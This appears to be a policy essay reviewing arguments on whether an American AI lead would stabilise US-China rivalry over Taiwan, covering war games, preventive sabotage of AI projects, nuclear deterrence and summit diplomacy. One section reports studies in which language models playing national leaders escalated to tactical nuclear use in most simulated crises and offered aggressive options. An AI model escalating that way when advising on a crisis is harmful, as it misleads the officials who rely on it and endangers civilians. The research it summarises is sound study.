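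The weapon in that game was a cyber exploit, and AI may not affect people in the same way. Players also know that nobody will die. But comparing the teams is still useful because they faced the same crisis with different capabilities. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* took a similar approach to AI, putting players with at least ten years of national security experience through a crisis and varying how much they knew. Games like these can show how a capability changes people's choices, but not how likely a nuclear war over Taiwan is.

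If the fear result holds outside games, a China that feels threatened by American AI may be less likely to lash out in a crisis than the threshold example suggests. The result does not refute Brands's theory about declining powers, because that theory concerns a deliberate choice made over years.

The overconfidence result is a much bigger problem for Brands's argument. He treats advantage as the basis of stability, but Schneider's players became more dangerous when they believed they had an advantage. In *Military History for the Modern Strategist* (2023), Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings surveys America's major wars since 1861 and finds that leaders were often overconfident too, expecting the wars to be easier than they were. An American president with the world's best AI could make the same mistake, as could a Chinese leader who thought China had found a way around the American lead.

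### Language models in simulated crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer versions have since replaced all three. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence.

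GPT-5.2 was fairly cautious in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. This is worrying for anyone who wants a model's advice in a fast-moving crisis.

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* summarizes an earlier study, from 2024, that found similar results. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each ran eight fictional countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes without warning. Those models are now far out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

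More recent work suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long and bitter border dispute. Both countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns, although earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect escalation. They then raised the stakes by giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons. According to the rest of the paper's title, nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

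In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses. Such comparisons help a little, but as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out, war games played by language models provide evidence about the models and do not show what Xi or an American president would do.

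Neither government is likely to put a model in command. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states will keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands, and that AI adds to the danger through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. A more realistic risk is that a tired officer asks a model for options and gets only aggressive ones. The officer still makes the decision, but automation bias makes it harder to reject the whole list.

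### Once the shooting starts

A small clash could also escalate. In *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson uses fictional scenarios to show how AI-enabled weapons in a limited fight in the Taiwan Strait might unintentionally lead to a nuclear exchange. The paradox is that nuclear weapons may make full-scale war less likely while making smaller attacks seem safer. A state that believes its opponent will stop short of nuclear war may try to seize territory or change the political status quo. Johnson argues that AI makes such a fight faster and more complex, and leaves people with less control over it.

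The scenarios are invented, so they show that such a chain of events is conceivable, but not how probable it is. They still raise a problem for Brands, because a lead in AI might persuade China not to invade but would not by itself stop a clash between ships or drones from escalating. Targeting software could even make inadvertent escalation more likely, for example by recommending an attack on a Chinese communications center without detecting that it also served nuclear forces.

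Brands wants swarms of drones for Taiwan. A threat to use them is more believable if they can attack without waiting for orders that China might jam. But deterrence also requires a promise not to attack China if it holds back. Lonergan warns that autonomy and speed can undermine that promise if leaders cannot call off an attack, or if the enemy doubts that they can. For example, if Chinese ships turned around halfway across the strait, Beijing would need to believe that the drones would not attack them.

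Lonergan expects AI's effects on deterrence to depend on how militaries use it and on what their opponents believe about it. She compares AI to electricity, which runs through many different systems, and does not expect it to have a single effect. On that view, Brands's claim that American advantage brings stability is too general.

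## What could keep the peace other than a US lead?

Most alternatives to Brands's argument start from the danger that one country might attack another's AI industry to stop it from reaching AGI first. This danger has little to do with Taiwan.

### Why a race to AGI could lead to an attack

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, examines this kind of preventive attack in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The attacker could hit laboratories, data centers, power lines or chip factories, corrupt the AI models themselves, or assassinate researchers. It could use missiles, or it could use hackers or saboteurs who might never be traced. Leaders are most tempted to attack when they think a rival is about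 to win the race and become far more powerful than they are.

A rough calculation, not Mueller's own, shows when an attack would look worthwhile. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that American AGI would ruin their country, and they score ruin at −100. Waiting has an expected score of −50. An attack with a 50 percent chance of stopping the American project would halve the danger, raising that score by 25 points. If the attack were a missile strike that would probably start a war, and they scored that risk at −60, they would wait. If it were covert sabotage, with a risk they scored at −10, they would go ahead.

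Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups, and each changes a different number in this example. Defenses lower the chance that the attack succeeds, threats of retaliation increase the harm the attacker expects in return, and reassurance reduces the fear that motivates the attack. A US lead in AI could help with defense and retaliation, but it would also increase that fear.

Threats are poor deterrents to covert attacks, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden does not expect punishment. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI projects may also not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own projects in exchange for damage to its rival's.

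China may have no interest in such an attack. Mueller points out that its leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what they need and try to put it to better use. That would suit China, which Brands himself thinks is good at applying AI.

A crisis over Taiwan would be about territory, and both governments would be watching ships and aircraft in a small area. A preventive attack on AI, by contrast, would depend on guesses about a rival's research, and it could come when relations seemed calm. But the two could merge. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Beijing could also slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chip factories, without attacking a data center in the United States.

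### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes using the danger of attack as a deterrent. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Each country would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, so none would try. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

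MAIM's great attraction is that it requires no trust. The United States and China would not have to sign a treaty or let in inspectors. A government that feared ruin would probably consider sabotage anyway, and saying so in advance might deter its rival from provoking it.

Michael Mazarr, another RAND political scientist, thinks the plan would make war more likely. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly which advance would be decisive, so there is also no obvious point at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a country that expected sabotage could try to reach a decisive advance before its rival acted.

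The number of targets matters less if a saboteur only has to spoil one important training run. But the saboteur would then need good intelligence on which run mattered, and that would be hard to get. The victim might also be unsure what had happened. If a training run failed during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might not know whether it was a software fault or the start of a war.

Mazarr also objects to the comparison with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, which is bad for crisis stability. MAIM also complicates Brands's argument, because under it a large enough American lead would itself give China a reason for sabotage.

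### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI and keep its own industry from falling decisively behind. It would make that industry and American society harder to disrupt, for example by dispersing and concealing data centers and building spare capacity. An attack would then achieve little, and the victim could still retaliate, which Mazarr compares to second-strike capability.

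Like Brands, Mazarr expects the advantage from AI to build gradually, with superintelligence arriving unevenly and in many small steps. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* supports this view. It finds no clear finish line in AI and reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months. The Chinese government has little reason to start a war over a gap that small.

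But progress might speed up sharply if AI systems began to build much better successors. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) describes this possibility as a main reason technology leaders called for slower development in 2026. If it happened, a two-month gap could suddenly matter a great deal.

RAND's "Rideout" strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, which would include one where the country loses its lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

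A promise not to attack reassures Beijing only if Beijing believes it, and Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Resilience is the more reliable half of both plans because a dispersed data center is harder to destroy whether or not the two sides trust each other. But Mueller warns that defenses are expensive, strict security can slow research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Taiwan's chip factories would be especially hard to protect because the United States cannot move or duplicate them quickly.

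The pace of the race also affects how vulnerable each side is. In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither country knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage's argument that racing companies neglect safety and security counts against this. The harm he describes seems more certain than the benefit Kreps describes, because companies already feel pressure to cut corners, whereas governments would have to choose to be open about work they regard as vital to national security.

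### Relying on nuclear weapons

Both countries already have a nuclear deterrent that does not depend on who leads in AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that AGI's effect on nuclear weapons matters more than who builds it first. If both arsenals still work, the winner of the race will not rule the world, because it cannot safely attack the loser. If AGI threatens those arsenals, everyone is in danger regardless of who wins. Countries might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. In Schneider's war game, players who feared for their command systems felt a similar temptation.

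James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the nuclear arsenals will survive. He argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that a country could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying an opponent's weapons first or by building a nearly perfect defense. An attacker would have to find and hit every launcher at once, and could not rehearse the strike under real conditions. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop an enemy from smuggling bombs into the country or delivering them by sea.

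Even a small nuclear arsenal gives a country a lot of protection. Fearon considers North Korea quite secure against invasion, though its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States. By the same reasoning, the United States could not conquer China even if AGI transformed the American economy.

Other writers think AI could undo this protection. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2026 that a gap in AI capability could endanger nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that superintelligent AI could use advanced sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib accept that he could be right, but point out that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

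Fearon has the stronger argument about what is possible, because a leader would have to risk the country on an untested attack. But Chinese leaders have to judge what an American president might believe. If they thought Washington had accepted Aschenbrenner's view, they could put their forces on hair-trigger alert even though Fearon is right.

Nuclear deterrence also has limits that matter for Taiwan. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate was not important enough to the United States to risk a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They expect the side with better conventional forces to win most such contests, and AGI could give one side a large conventional advantage.

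Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side can raise the risk of nuclear war until the other gives up, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more about what is at stake. Taiwan is one of his examples. China may well care more, since it regards the island as its own territory. That gives the United States a reason to want conventional forces that can stop an invasion without a nuclear threat. Brands's argument for a US advantage is strongest in cases like this, where nuclear weapons are least useful.

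But defending Taiwan may not require the kind of lead Brands wants. Fearon suspects that once several countries have AI, it will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. An army crossing a strait should be especially exposed. He also warns that if China got the technology first, it could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. On his account, the United States must avoid falling far behind, which is less demanding than staying well ahead.

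### Brands on Cold War ideas

Brands thinks Cold War ideas about stability "conceal strategic traps" when strategists apply them to AI. Alnajar quotes the phrase without listing the traps, so the possible traps below are inferences from the rival proposals, not Brands's own list.

Arms control is one candidate, but a treaty on AI would be harder to verify than one on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, whereas the same AI model can write business software and plan a military operation. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that verification would require access to both countries' military and economic secrets. They instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example through special hardware.

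China might also sign limits and ignore them. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a Virginia think tank, argues that American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It cites Soviet arms control as a precedent, but the Soviet record is mixed. Moscow ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 ban, which had no inspections, but it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty that had them. So verification matters more than the character of the government that signs.

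It may also be a mistake to assume that equality is stable. American and Soviet negotiators came to accept rough parity in long-range nuclear weapons, but parity in AI might leave China free to use its larger navy and its position close to Taiwan. This would fit Brands's view that American advantage keeps the peace, but it doesn't rule out nuclear deterrence as an alternative. The nuclear balance still exists, so Fearon isn't proposing an AI version of it.

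### Can Washington seek both a lead and a deal?

Brands does not oppose every limit on AI. In his AEI column *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (September 16, 2026), he argued that if the United States is considering a pause or a slower pace, it must get serious about ensuring that China shows the same restraint. The title suggests he thinks the United States can slow down and keep its lead.

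In theory, the United States could pace its AI research and still keep its main advantage over China. Parrack defines pacing as doing frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power spent on it, while continuing to put AI to use. He argues that the US lead in research is only a few months, but that the country has about nine times China's AI computing power, and a cap on research would leave most of that larger advantage in place.

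It would also have little effect on the defense of Taiwan. The Pentagon could keep buying drones and training crews to use them while AI labs slowed work on the next generation of models. Brands's distinction between inventing AI and applying it makes this combination easier to justify.

But the terms that make a deal safe for Washington make it unattractive to Beijing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual agreement. Tighter technology controls would be one way to carry out that threat, but they could also give Beijing a motive to look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait, which is what Rhodium Group fears.

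China Books Review's *Before parity* doubts that pressure can produce a serious agreement. Based on Soviet behavior, it predicts no credible talks on controlling AI until China has comparable capabilities. The history partly supports this. Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when the two sides were much closer to equal. But Moscow also accepted a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead. A weaker country can accept a limit that serves its own interests, especially if the limit does not stop it from catching up.

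*Before parity* proposes one rule of that kind. When a new model greatly exceeded the state of the art, its developer's country would wait so that others could strengthen their defenses, and China would promise to do the same if it moved ahead. The rule burdens the leader more at first, but it protects the United States if it loses the lead.

It is hard to judge from American writing how Beijing would interpret an offer to slow down, and Alnajar notes that no Chinese author appears in Brands's book. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that experts there expect a gradual contest rather than a sudden moment of strategic defeat. They think that wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model, and that open models can win China influence abroad. If so, Beijing has little reason to attack American AI projects, but also little reason to concede much in exchange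 for a slowdown. If the offer came alongside tighter chip controls, Beijing would probably see it as another attempt to hold China back.

American companies may be as big an obstacle to an AI safety deal as China. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Silicon Valley leaders often say China leaves them no choice but to race, although they seem to face the fiercest pressure from one another. According to the Center for American Progress, leading companies endorsed coordinated pacing but have not started a formal pause, and some key groups may not engage until Washington or Beijing treats it as at least a possibility.

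### Where the talks stand

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and included no way to verify compliance. It addressed the fear that a machine might launch a nuclear attack, but not the fear that one country might use AI to disarm or dominate the other.

By September 2026, AI risk had moved to the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Neither country was ready to slow down, but Gewirtz and Sheehan argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries still had plenty to discuss. Axios reported after the summit that Washington had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue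 amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control," as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

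In AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026), Brands called the meeting "ridiculous" and argued that vicious proxy wars between great powers had become normal. He is right that a vague promise about human control would do little to stop a war over Taiwan, because people would make the important decisions in such a war anyway.

The incident channel could be more useful. If an American training run failed or a Chinese data center lost power while ships were gathering around Taiwan, officials could use the channel to ask what had happened before treating the failure as an attack. The channel would help only if both governments answered quickly and had some reason to believe each other.
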